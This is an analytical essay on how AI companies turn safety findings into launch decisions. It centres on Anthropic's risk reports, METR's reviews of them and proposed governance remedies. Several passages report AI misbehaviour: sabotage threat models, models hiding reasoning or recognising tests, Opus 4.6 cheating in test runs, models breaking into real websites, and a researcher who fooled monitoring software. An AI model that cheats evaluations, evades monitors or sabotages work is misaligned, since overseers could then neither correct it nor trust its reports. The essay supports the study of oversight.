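Companies can supply the missing step with a rule set in advance. They can decide to treat a model as over a threshold whenever they cannot show that it is under, as OpenAI says it has done. They can also add a safety margin. With a margin of six problems, the invented model that solved 34 out of 60 would have counted as reaching its threshold of 40 without any argument. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin to cover weak elicitation, improvements in the model after the assessment and the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. The paper also reports that companies often fail to include one.

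A company may have a clear rule for each danger but no rule for judging a model that is, say, safe on biology, doubtful on cybersecurity and hard to assess on manipulation. Other industries sometimes add up weighted scores, or accept more of one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction in another. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether these methods suit AI, where the harms range from economic damage to the erosion of trust and some are much easier to measure than others. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A drafter with a dozen separate findings and no agreed way to combine them may reasonably report them without an overall recommendation.

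This cause does not depend on factions, since a careful tester working alone would have the same trouble. Factions have more influence on what happens next, because they can fight over which side has the burden of proof.

### Wording that everyone can sign

Committees often reach agreement by choosing words that their members understand differently. In 1951, for example, a US national intelligence estimate, a joint judgement by the country's intelligence agencies, described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, wrote in "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed they were much lower.

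Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all agreed to the sentence, apparently without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant.

The board members agreed on the phrase without bargaining because it was loose enough to fit everyone's opinion. But a group that knows it is divided has a stronger reason to choose such a phrase, especially if its members fear that an executive will ignore a split committee. If one reviewer wants to hold a model back and another wants to release it, both may sign a sentence that supports "release with appropriate monitoring". One may be thinking of a person checking every suspicious conversation, and the other of an automated filter that is already running.

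An ambiguous recommendation is harder to detect than a missing one because it looks like a real recommendation. An executive can do almost anything and still be following it. One who wants to launch will probably adopt the weaker reading, and the reviewer who intended the stronger one has already signed the assessment.

Reviewers may agree to milder wording because they were persuaded. One who arrived convinced that a model was dangerous may change her mind after hearing how the safeguards work, and the final text should reflect that. To tell whether milder wording reflects persuasion or hides a disagreement, an outsider would need earlier drafts or each member's private estimate, as Kent obtained from his colleagues. AI companies do not normally publish either, so outsiders cannot tell how often assessments lose a recommendation because the wording hides a disagreement. This requires some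 difference of opinion among reviewers, but not factions.

### Assessing a risk and accepting it

Some assessments contain no advice because their authors believe advice is somebody else's job. This idea has a long history in public health. In the 1970s, American agencies had bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and critics accused them of letting politics into the science. Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the people who assess risks from those who regulate them, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

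*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 National Research Council report, defines risk assessment as using the available facts to determine how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. It defines risk management as choosing what to do, which also involves engineering, economic, social and political concerns. The report recommends that agencies keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two, and argues that blurring them had caused some of the controversy over regulation.

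But the committee rejected the proposal to move risk assessment into a separate organisation. It found no clear advantage in any one administrative structure, and thought the basic problem was a lack of scientific knowledge, which reorganisation could not fix. Assessors in a separate body would also be slower to provide the information regulators needed. The committee wanted assessors and regulators to keep talking. Instead of separating them, it proposed written assessments, independent scientific review and common guidelines.

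D. Warner North, a member of that committee, later stressed how easily people could misread its 1983 study. In remarks summarised in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), he said the study had advocated "conceptual distinction, not separation", and that one could argue practice had gone too far in keeping the two apart. The study therefore supports labelling findings and advice separately at an AI company, but it gives much less support to keeping assessors away from the decision or forbidding them to discuss it.

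The committee also recognised that a finding is never purely factual. Assessors often have data only on high doses of a chemical, for example, and must choose a mathematical model to estimate the effect of low ones. Several scientifically plausible models may give different answers. AI testers face a similar choice when they use a week of their own attempts to estimate what a determined criminal could do in a year. The committee proposed that agencies settle such choices in advance through guidelines, and that assessors explain in writing why they chose their method.

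Ziosi and colleagues describe how risk standards in other industries similarly separate analysing a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. AI companies apply this separation unevenly. Anthropic's risk reports must weigh benefits against risks, but OpenAI's reports to the SAG need not, so an assessment at one company may contain advice that the equivalent assessment at another lacks.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage staff from putting a recommendation in writing. In American litigation, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, which is how New Mexico obtained the messages about Meta's chatbots. If a company released a model against written advice and the model then contributed to a death, the victim's lawyers would show that advice to a jury. Staff who foresee this might give their opinion aloud, or send it to a company lawyer hoping that legal privilege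 will protect it. This motive is plausible but unconfirmed, since there is no public evidence that an AI company has told its staff to keep advice on a release out of writing.

The law can also encourage companies to write more down. A company is easier to defend if it can show that it considered a danger carefully. Ziosi and colleagues note that some regulations require developers to give their reasons for proceeding with a release. But a company can satisfy such a requirement by recording why it went ahead, without recording that some of its staff advised against it.

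### Whether findings without advice are enough

Assessors can reasonably report their findings without recommending a decision. They know about laboratory protocols or network attacks, but probably less about the company's finances, its legal position or what its rivals are about to release. Deciding to accept a risk on behalf of the public also involves values, on which testers have no special authority. If the chief executive has to make that choice openly, outsiders know whom to hold responsible. The same finding can also inform several decisions, since a model too dangerous to sell might be acceptable for a small group of staff to use.

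Leaving out the recommendation may also make the findings more believable, because an executive has reason to doubt the numbers of a tester who is campaigning for a delay. But the tester still wants the delay even if her report doesn't recommend it. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, the adviser only describes the risk, and the executive distrusts her description because he knows what she hopes he will do.

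A rule against advice can make matters worse, because people barred from arguing for an outcome openly can argue for it through the findings. They can choose a harsher test, a wider margin or a more alarming phrase. An executive can weigh an open recommendation and disagree with it, but may not notice a slanted choice of method. The National Research Council's remedy is to give written reasons for each such choice, which helps only if someone with enough expertise reads them.

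An assessor who reports findings without advice also assumes that the executive can work out what they imply. This is realistic in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. An engineer can report just an estimated frequency because anyone can compare it with the official limit. OpenAI's standard for safeguards has no such number. A tester who has spent a month with a model may be the best judge of whether its safeguards are good enough, and a report that leaves out her opinion wastes much of what she has learned.

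An assessment with no single recommendation can also leave no one responsible for the decision. After an accident, the assessors may be able to say truthfully that they didn't make the decision, and the executives that nobody advised them against it.

The effect of leaving out a recommendation depends on what happens by default. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so a report that reaches no conclusion leaves the drug off the market. An AI company usually sets its own launch date. If an assessment arrives a week before that date with a list of findings and no recommendation, the launch will probably go ahead as planned, just as if the assessment had advised it.

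## What published risk reports show about disagreement

AI companies keep most of the arguments behind their safety assessments private. Anthropic is a partial exception. Since 2025 it has published several risk reports on its models and let critics publish reviews of some of those reports. No other AI company appears to have made as much of this public.

The published reports differ somewhat from what Anthropic's executives read. Anthropic removes passages that could help people misuse a model or reveal commercial secrets, and it sometimes revises a report after reviewers comment. Reviewers also see material that the public does not. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator saw five redacted passages and a draft of an internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR thought the redacted passages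 made little difference, but the private answers led it to drop or soften several objections. An executive with the same access might have found the report more convincing than the public would.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a document that the RSP might one day require. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly spoil a safety experiment or copy itself outside the company. They focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began drafting, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

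In the full report, Anthropic (2025) argues from three claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The authors applied these claims to nine routes by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. They were least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm Anthropic, but they also considered this route the furthest from catastrophic harm. They gave no probability for the overall risk because they did not think they understood the nine routes well enough to agree on a figure.

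One of the two groups that reviewed the work was Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote its review. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the report's lead author said that this team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and redid much of the analysis. He said it disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Hubinger's agreement is consistent with his later warning about human extinction, because the report covers only the models of summer 2025.

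METR, the other reviewer, accepted the conclusion and the first claim but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that a model trying to deceive its testers would have to plan the deception in its written reasoning, where staff could read it. METR replied that training might make concealment something like an instinct, which needs no written plan. A model might also learn to recognise a test without writing that down. Good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence of good intentions than Anthropic supposed.

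How serious this objection was depended partly on how Anthropic had trained the model. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider's question had therefore led Anthropic to correct a fact that one of the three main claims relied on.

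METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection casts real doubt on a claim without affecting the main conclusion, and a critical one probably would affect it. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version had 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new. None was critical. METR had few ways to check what Anthropic told it. It planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

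Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews. They thought more time and discussion would have resolved some of the remaining disagreements, but decided to publish instead of waiting for consensus on "potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions". Customers were already using Opus 4, and it had not crossed the threshold that would have made such a report compulsory, so leaving the disagreements unresolved mattered much less than it would have if a launch had depended on the answer.

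### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote two reports about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covers the same danger as the pilot and gives almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible". The broader *Risk Report*, the first under the rewritten RSP, also rates the risks from automated research and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It rates the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

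The rating for automated research depended on whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic could no longer settle this with tests. The model scored near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold beyond which Anthropic could no longer use that test to rule out the ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on asking its staff.

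It surveyed 16 technical employees. The main question was whether improvements to the software around the model could turn it into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic counted a respondent as saying yes if they put the chance above 50%. The answers changed between the first round and the published result:

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After Anthropic followed up |
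|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It had contacted the five people who first gave a higher answer. It said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Staff also reported that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

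Checking surprising answers is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the high ones. Suppose three of the 16 people had misread the question, two answering "likely" by mistake and one "unlikely". Checking only the high answers would correct the first two errors and leave the third. The final count would look more accurate than the first but would lean further towards safety.

### METR's objections to the survey

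METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. The review's most damaging objection was that the lowest answer staff could choose was "below 50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance would give the same answer as someone who saw a 1% chance. Even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

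METR also thought the wording might encourage low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its first line told staff that their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR called the wording, the small sample and the follow-up messages minor issues. It had seen only summaries of the messages but had no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone. It worried more that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their own work, a problem it had found in earlier experiments with software developers.

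Two further objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before other fields, and so treated it as an early warning for them, but gave no argument for that assumption. It also reasoned that a model that could not fully automate AI research posed little risk of this kind. But METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

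METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. Customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of science, and METR had run its own evaluations. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

Anthropic's executives could not have known how those months would go when they approved the launch. They may have had better evidence than the public, since Anthropic privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and other data that METR found useful. But METR thought it also needed outside evidence. The argument for launching may have been weak even if the launch turned out well.

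The separate sabotage report was meant to reduce this dependence on judgement, but according to METR's review, its main evidence for limits on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was the same survey of 16 people. METR accepted the overall rating but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from its testers. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs and its predecessor in five, though it had not measured the two models in the same way.

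Anthropic responded to much of this criticism. It revised the sabotage report within three weeks of giving METR the first version, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. For the automated-research section, METR expected Anthropic to state that one respondent had never answered directly and to add that the question had been about "modest" software improvements. Those changes would correct the description of the survey, but they could not fix the answer scale or the sample, because the staff had already answered.

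Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews. It vetoed neither and requested no changes to the harsher one. A veto would have been noticeable, because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way. The bigger limitation was timing, because when METR finished the harsher review on 27 April, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in limited release. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, covers that model and includes a section on attempts to defeat the company's monitoring of training, a kind of test that METR had recommended in March.

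### The higher rating of August 2026

In its second full risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the category that replaced sabotage, from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. On his account, the claims add up to a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Doubt usually disappears as a finding moves up a company, but here it raised the rating. The increase may understate how much Anthropic's view had shifted, because the new rating may cover a narrower danger. In February the category included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations, while thezvi reports that the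 August version excludes honest mistakes.

Thezvi agrees with the new rating but not with much of the reasoning. Most of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that the models are poor at acting covertly. Anthropic concedes that this might be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail. He complains that it makes several such concessions without changing its conclusions. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

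An experiment inside Anthropic gives some support to both the company and its critics. In a progress report for June, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks there acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can with a model that reasons in writing. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

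The August report also revealed a mistake with the classifiers, or automated filters, that Anthropic uses to block conversations seeking help with biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in this protection that the company had not noticed, and says the risk rating for known weapons got worse in retrospect. The gap apparently concerned contractors, based on the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the real danger may have been slight.

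The gap seems to have been open when Anthropic wrote its February report, which listed real-time classifiers first among the protections against known weapons. Nobody had noticed the problem, so the report could be wrong without anyone suppressing a warning. METR could not have raised it either, because it had reviewed the section on automated research but not the two sections on weapons.

Anthropic had become less confident about automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to the blog ai.rud.is, the rating "stays at 'low'", and the best tests no longer distinguish between models. But the February summary had put this risk at "very low", so either the rating rose at some point or the blog was using the word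 loosely. Anthropic itself had called the same risk both "low" and "very low" within a few pages in February, which shows how hard it is to tell a small change from a slip when ratings are given in words.

Anthropic also reworded two of its thresholds, according to The Next Web. The one for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. There is a fair argument for the change, since a good textbook also helps an attacker, and a threshold that every capable model crosses is not much use. Thezvi thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help.

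The August report includes an unusual source of dissent, a formal review by Claude, the model family under assessment. Claude raised the concern that Anthropic's training might make its models look good on the tests it uses to judge them. Thezvi shares this concern. Claude had also read an account of an incident that Anthropic redacted from the public version. There was no commissioned outside review to compare with Claude's, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request one. Anthropic does not appear to have published another full risk report by early December 2026.

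### From a rating to a decision

After rating the risks, a company still has to decide whether to proceed. Anthropic explained that decision in a few sentences in February. It wrote that its development and deployment of AI "to date pass a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. As examples, it listed discounts for nonprofits, safety methods that other developers could copy, and advice to governments. It did not estimate how large the benefits or the risks were.

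Anthropic cautioned that building powerful models may speed up its competitors, and that it was not obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers the overall danger. A reader could therefore accept every rating in the report and still reject its conclusion. The conclusion is also retrospective. The section for reviewing decisions to continue or stop was nearly empty, because this was the first report of its kind, and it contained no advice about the next model.

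The August report led to clearer decisions, though they are only loosely connected to the ratings. Anthropic decided not to pause its most capable models, not to slow development broadly, and to keep its unreleased "Model 2" for internal use. Thezvi could only guess why Anthropic kept Model 2 internal. It might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. These reasons would have very different implications for the next model.

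OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, including the safety overview it published on the day of release, make a useful comparison.

| Document | Main finding | Advice on what to do | Known disagreement | Can a reader tell what the authors wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | None on release; possible new safeguards in an appendix | METR and the Stress-Testing team, on parts of the argument | No |
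| Anthropic's sabotage report, February 2026 | Same rating for Opus 4.6 | None on release | METR, on whether the model could hide bad goals | Only by inference, since the model was already on sale |
| Anthropic's risk report, February 2026 | Three risks very low, one low | Activities so far are justified | METR, on the evidence about automated research | Broadly, to carry on |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Misalignment risk is low, up from very low | No pause; Model 2 stays internal | Claude's review and outside commentators | Mostly, but not why Model 2 stays internal |
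| OpenAI on Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, with sufficient safeguards | Release, with limits on cyber abilities | None published | Yes, but only the company's decision |

OpenAI's documents are easier to act on because they concern one model and one release, but they record no internal disagreement. Anthropic's reports describe disputes in much more detail, though they contain much less about the decision whether to release a model. METR's reviews contain plain advice, such as raising the share of internal coding sessions that Anthropic monitors from 10% to nearly 100%. None of it concerns whether to release a model.

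### Scientific or factional

The published disagreements look mostly scientific. The reviewers disputed particular claims but accepted the overall rating in all three reports they assessed. Many disputes ended when Anthropic supplied a missing fact, which is how arguments about evidence usually end. Negotiators would be more likely to trade one point for another, and the reviews show no sign of that.

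The mistakes also included both overstatements and understatements of risk. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably exaggerated how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. A faction trying to make the model look safe would have corrected that figure before anyone asked. METR found the news only partly reassuring, since other experiments might contain undetected errors.

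However, four of the five known corrections were to errors that had made Anthropic's models or safeguards look better than they were. The five errors involved that experiment, the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, the respondent who never answered, the missing word "modest" and the gap in the classifiers. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least four out of five would favour the company about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. It is weaker still because reviewers look harder for understated danger than for overstated danger.

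The published reviews are poor evidence about factions, though. The pilot appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and its critics were another alignment team and a safety nonprofit. Nobody in these exchanges spoke for the product team or for whoever set the launch date. Most of the arguments also took place after customers had the model, too late to delay the launch. If staff fought over whether to launch Opus 4.6, they did so before METR began its work.

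The survey is harder to classify because either a group that wanted to launch or a busy researcher who sincerely believed the model was far from the threshold might have produced it. Either might have named the safety level in the title, grouped every probability below 50% into one answer and questioned only the people who gave inconvenient answers. Anthropic disclosed the five original answers in the system card for Opus 4.6, which is evidence against deliberate concealment, but someone who read only the *Risk Report* would not have known about them.

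Factions are more likely to have disagreed over the reworded threshold for novel weapons, because no experiment can determine how much help from a model is too much, and the answer affects what protections Anthropic needs before it can sell a model. Anthropic has published the old and new wording, but apparently none of the discussion that led from one to the other. Earlier drafts, with the names of those who proposed and opposed each one, would help show whether there was such a dispute.

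## Ways to bring disagreement before the decision-makers

Early drafts and private comments may show that staff disagreed about a threshold, but executives rarely read them. By the time an assessment reaches executives, staff have often settled their disagreements or stopped arguing. Scholars, lawmakers and companies have proposed ways to bring unresolved disagreements to decision-makers. Some proposals make staff argue in front of executives, and others send information directly to directors or the public.

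### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a Stanford political scientist, accepted that officials compete and asked how a president could benefit. In "The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy" (1972), he worried about debates that end before the president hears them. Advisers may settle their differences in private and present a unanimous recommendation, rely on an assumption that only its supporters have checked, or leave an unpopular option with no one to argue for it.

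Under multiple advocacy, officials with different views argue in front of the president, who then chooses. George set three conditions for this. No side should be much weaker than the others in influence, competence, information, analytical support or bargaining skill. The president has to participate enough to keep the debate honest, and there has to be enough time to debate.

Rivals will not keep the contest fair by themselves, so George wanted a custodian, such as the president's national security assistant, to do it. The custodian would strengthen the weaker side, find someone to argue for a neglected option and arrange independent checks on key assumptions. George thought that a custodian who also pushed his own policies would do this badly.

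OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to meet these conditions. If Leike was right that the Superalignment team lacked computing power, it could not produce evidence on equal terms with the teams building products. The single week given to the GPT-4o evaluations left little time for debate. The obvious custodians, the chair of OpenAI's SAG and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, do not have the neutral role George had in mind. The chair has the final say on the SAG's recommendation, and the officer helps make the launch decision.

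The evidence for multiple advocacy is mostly historical. In *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), John Burke and Fred Greenstein compared two decisions about whether to go to war in Vietnam. Dwight Eisenhower, who stayed out in 1954, had his advisers debate in front of him. Lyndon Johnson's advisers were less likely to confront each other's arguments before he escalated the war in 1965. This favours George's idea, but Eisenhower also had far more military experience and faced a different situation, either of which might explain why only Johnson went to war.

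A custodian who wanted a launch could assign the case for delay to a poor speaker, or to someone with no access to the test logs. The executive would then believe he had heard both sides, and might launch with more confidence than if nobody had argued.

### Paying advocates to take sides

Two partisans can serve a company better than one balanced assessor, though many companies would prefer the single assessor. "Advocates" (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, shows why this can happen when the assessor has to search for evidence and nobody can see how hard he looks.

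A simplified version of their model shows the problem. Suppose a company needs someone to look for evidence that an AI model is dangerous and for evidence that its safeguards work. Each search takes effort worth 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The executive delays the launch if only the evidence of danger turns up, and launches in full if only the evidence for the safeguards does. If both searches succeed or both fail, he chooses a limited release. He can't observe effort, so he can base pay only on the decision.

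A single investigator receives a bonus, *w*, if his findings lead to a delay or a full launch. On average he gains:

One search: 0.4*w* − 1

Two searches: (2 × 0.4 × 0.6)*w* − 2 = 0.48*w* − 2

The second search adds little to his expected bonus because its findings may cancel out those of the first. He will do both only if the bonus is at least 12.5, and a bonus of that size costs the company 6 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would be large enough to make him do both. This calculation assumes he commits to both searches at the start, because if he could stop after finding something, he always would.

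Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays each one only if the decision goes their way. When both search, each wins 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make the effort worthwhile. The company pays only about 2 on average for both searches.

An advocate has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side. Dewatripont and Tirole considered this problem, and competition provides some protection because the opponent has a reason to look for whatever the advocate left out. But the opponent needs access to the same evidence. If the launch team controls the test logs, an advocate for delay may never find the result that would have convinced the decision-makers.

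AI companies do not appear to pay staff according to the outcome of a safety assessment, and a bonus for blocking launches would create its own problems. Promotions and reputations may have a similar effect, but an employee assigned to argue for delay may own shares that give them a reason to lose the argument.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

When a team is unanimous, an executive can ask someone to act as devil's advocate, who criticises the team's plan but need not offer another. Researchers have compared this with a more elaborate method called dialectical inquiry, in which one side proposes a plan and the other builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions.

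Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, "Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making", combined the results of experiments that compared these two methods with an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers received advice without organised criticism. Devil's advocacy, the simpler of the two methods, led to better decisions than the expert approach. Schwenk found no reliable advantage for dialectical inquiry.

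David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) compared both methods with ordinary consensus in groups working on a business case. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and examined their assumptions better, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, readier to accept the decision and keener to keep working together. This matters to a company that needs the same people to run the next evaluation.

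An assigned critic may also have less effect than a sincere one. "Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent" (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, describes an experiment in which some groups faced a sincere dissenter and others faced someone openly assigned to disagree. The group either didn't know the assigned critic's real opinion, knew that it matched the argument, or knew that it contradicted the argument. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three assigned critics.

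In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps people treated the criticism as an exercise and felt better prepared after answering it. Both experiments measured people's thoughts during short discussions, so they are little help in predicting whether a company with years of evidence and money at stake would make a better decision. But they suggest that an executive should not treat an assigned critic as a replacement for a tester who is actually worried.

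A leader can also make sincere dissenters harmless by treating them as devil's advocates. James Thomson, who worked in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described this in "How Could Vietnam Happen?" (1968). When George Ball, the under secretary of state, expressed doubts about the war, colleagues encouraged him to become the resident devil's advocate. He got to speak, the others could feel that they had listened, and the policy continued. A safety researcher whom everyone expects to object could likewise be heard without affecting the decision.

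A company cannot create sincere disagreement on demand, but it can make existing disagreement more likely to reach its executives. Before a meeting, each reviewer could write down a probability and what they would do, and the executive could receive all the answers with names removed. Sherman Kent found that analysts who had agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility" meant different probabilities by it, which written estimates would have revealed. A chair would also find it hard to play down disagreement in these answers, unless the chair had chosen the reviewers.

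### Internal audit

None of these methods helps much if the executive already knows about the disagreement and doesn't pass it on. Directors then need a source of information inside the company that does not depend on the chief executive. In many large companies this source is the internal audit team, which checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board, usually through an audit committee.

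Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI made the case for internal audit at AI companies in "Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function" (2023). In the standard three-lines model he used, product and research teams manage risks in their daily work, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. At an AI company, auditors might compare the evaluations in a report with the logs, check whether staff followed the company's policy, and tell the board about weaknesses. Schuett also suggested that they could be a contact point for whistleblowers.

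The accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom shows how employees can bring a problem to the board and how executives can obstruct them. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and her team found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and the board soon fired Sullivan. Without direct access to the committee, Cooper would have had to report the fraud to Sullivan, who was responsible for it.

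But auditors can't check a judgement that a model "may" have crossed a threshold the way they check an account against a receipt. Auditors without technical knowledge might confirm that staff completed every step of a poor assessment, which would falsely reassure directors. Schuett presented his proposal as a sensible first step that might not be enough. Executives could also weaken the audit team by controlling its budget, or by staffing it with people who hope to return to the teams they audit.

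Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for regular internal reviews of how the company carries out the policy but does not specify who conducts them or whether the reviewers report to the board. About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a risk report without checking whether its conclusions were correct.

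### Staff readers and reviews for the Trust

Anthropic also relies on its employees to notice when a report is misleading. Under the July 2026 policy, it shares final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them, and a version with minimal redactions with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July, Anthropic had promised the unredacted report to everyone with regular clearance. It explained that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

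A drafter who knows that 200 colleagues will read the full text has good reason to be careful. A faction would also struggle to find 200 readers who all agreed with it, although the policy has no rule for choosing them. But staff receive the final report, so most of them probably see it after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Wide circulation also did not expose the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which apparently existed when the company wrote its February report. Recipients may not have known about the gap, or may not have read that section closely.

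Employees can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy. They can choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one recipient must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. In March, Anthropic published an expanded procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. But an employee who thinks a risk rating is too low may have no violation to report.

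If the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, Anthropic must arrange a public or private review of all or part of a risk report. The company chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, but the Trust must approve them. Reviewing organisations cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with its staff. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, explain where they disagree with it, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

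If the Trust doesn't request such a review, Anthropic has to commission one only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and redactions prevent the public from judging the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far. In March GovAI criticised these conditions as narrow and wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request a review in April, which addresses part of that criticism.

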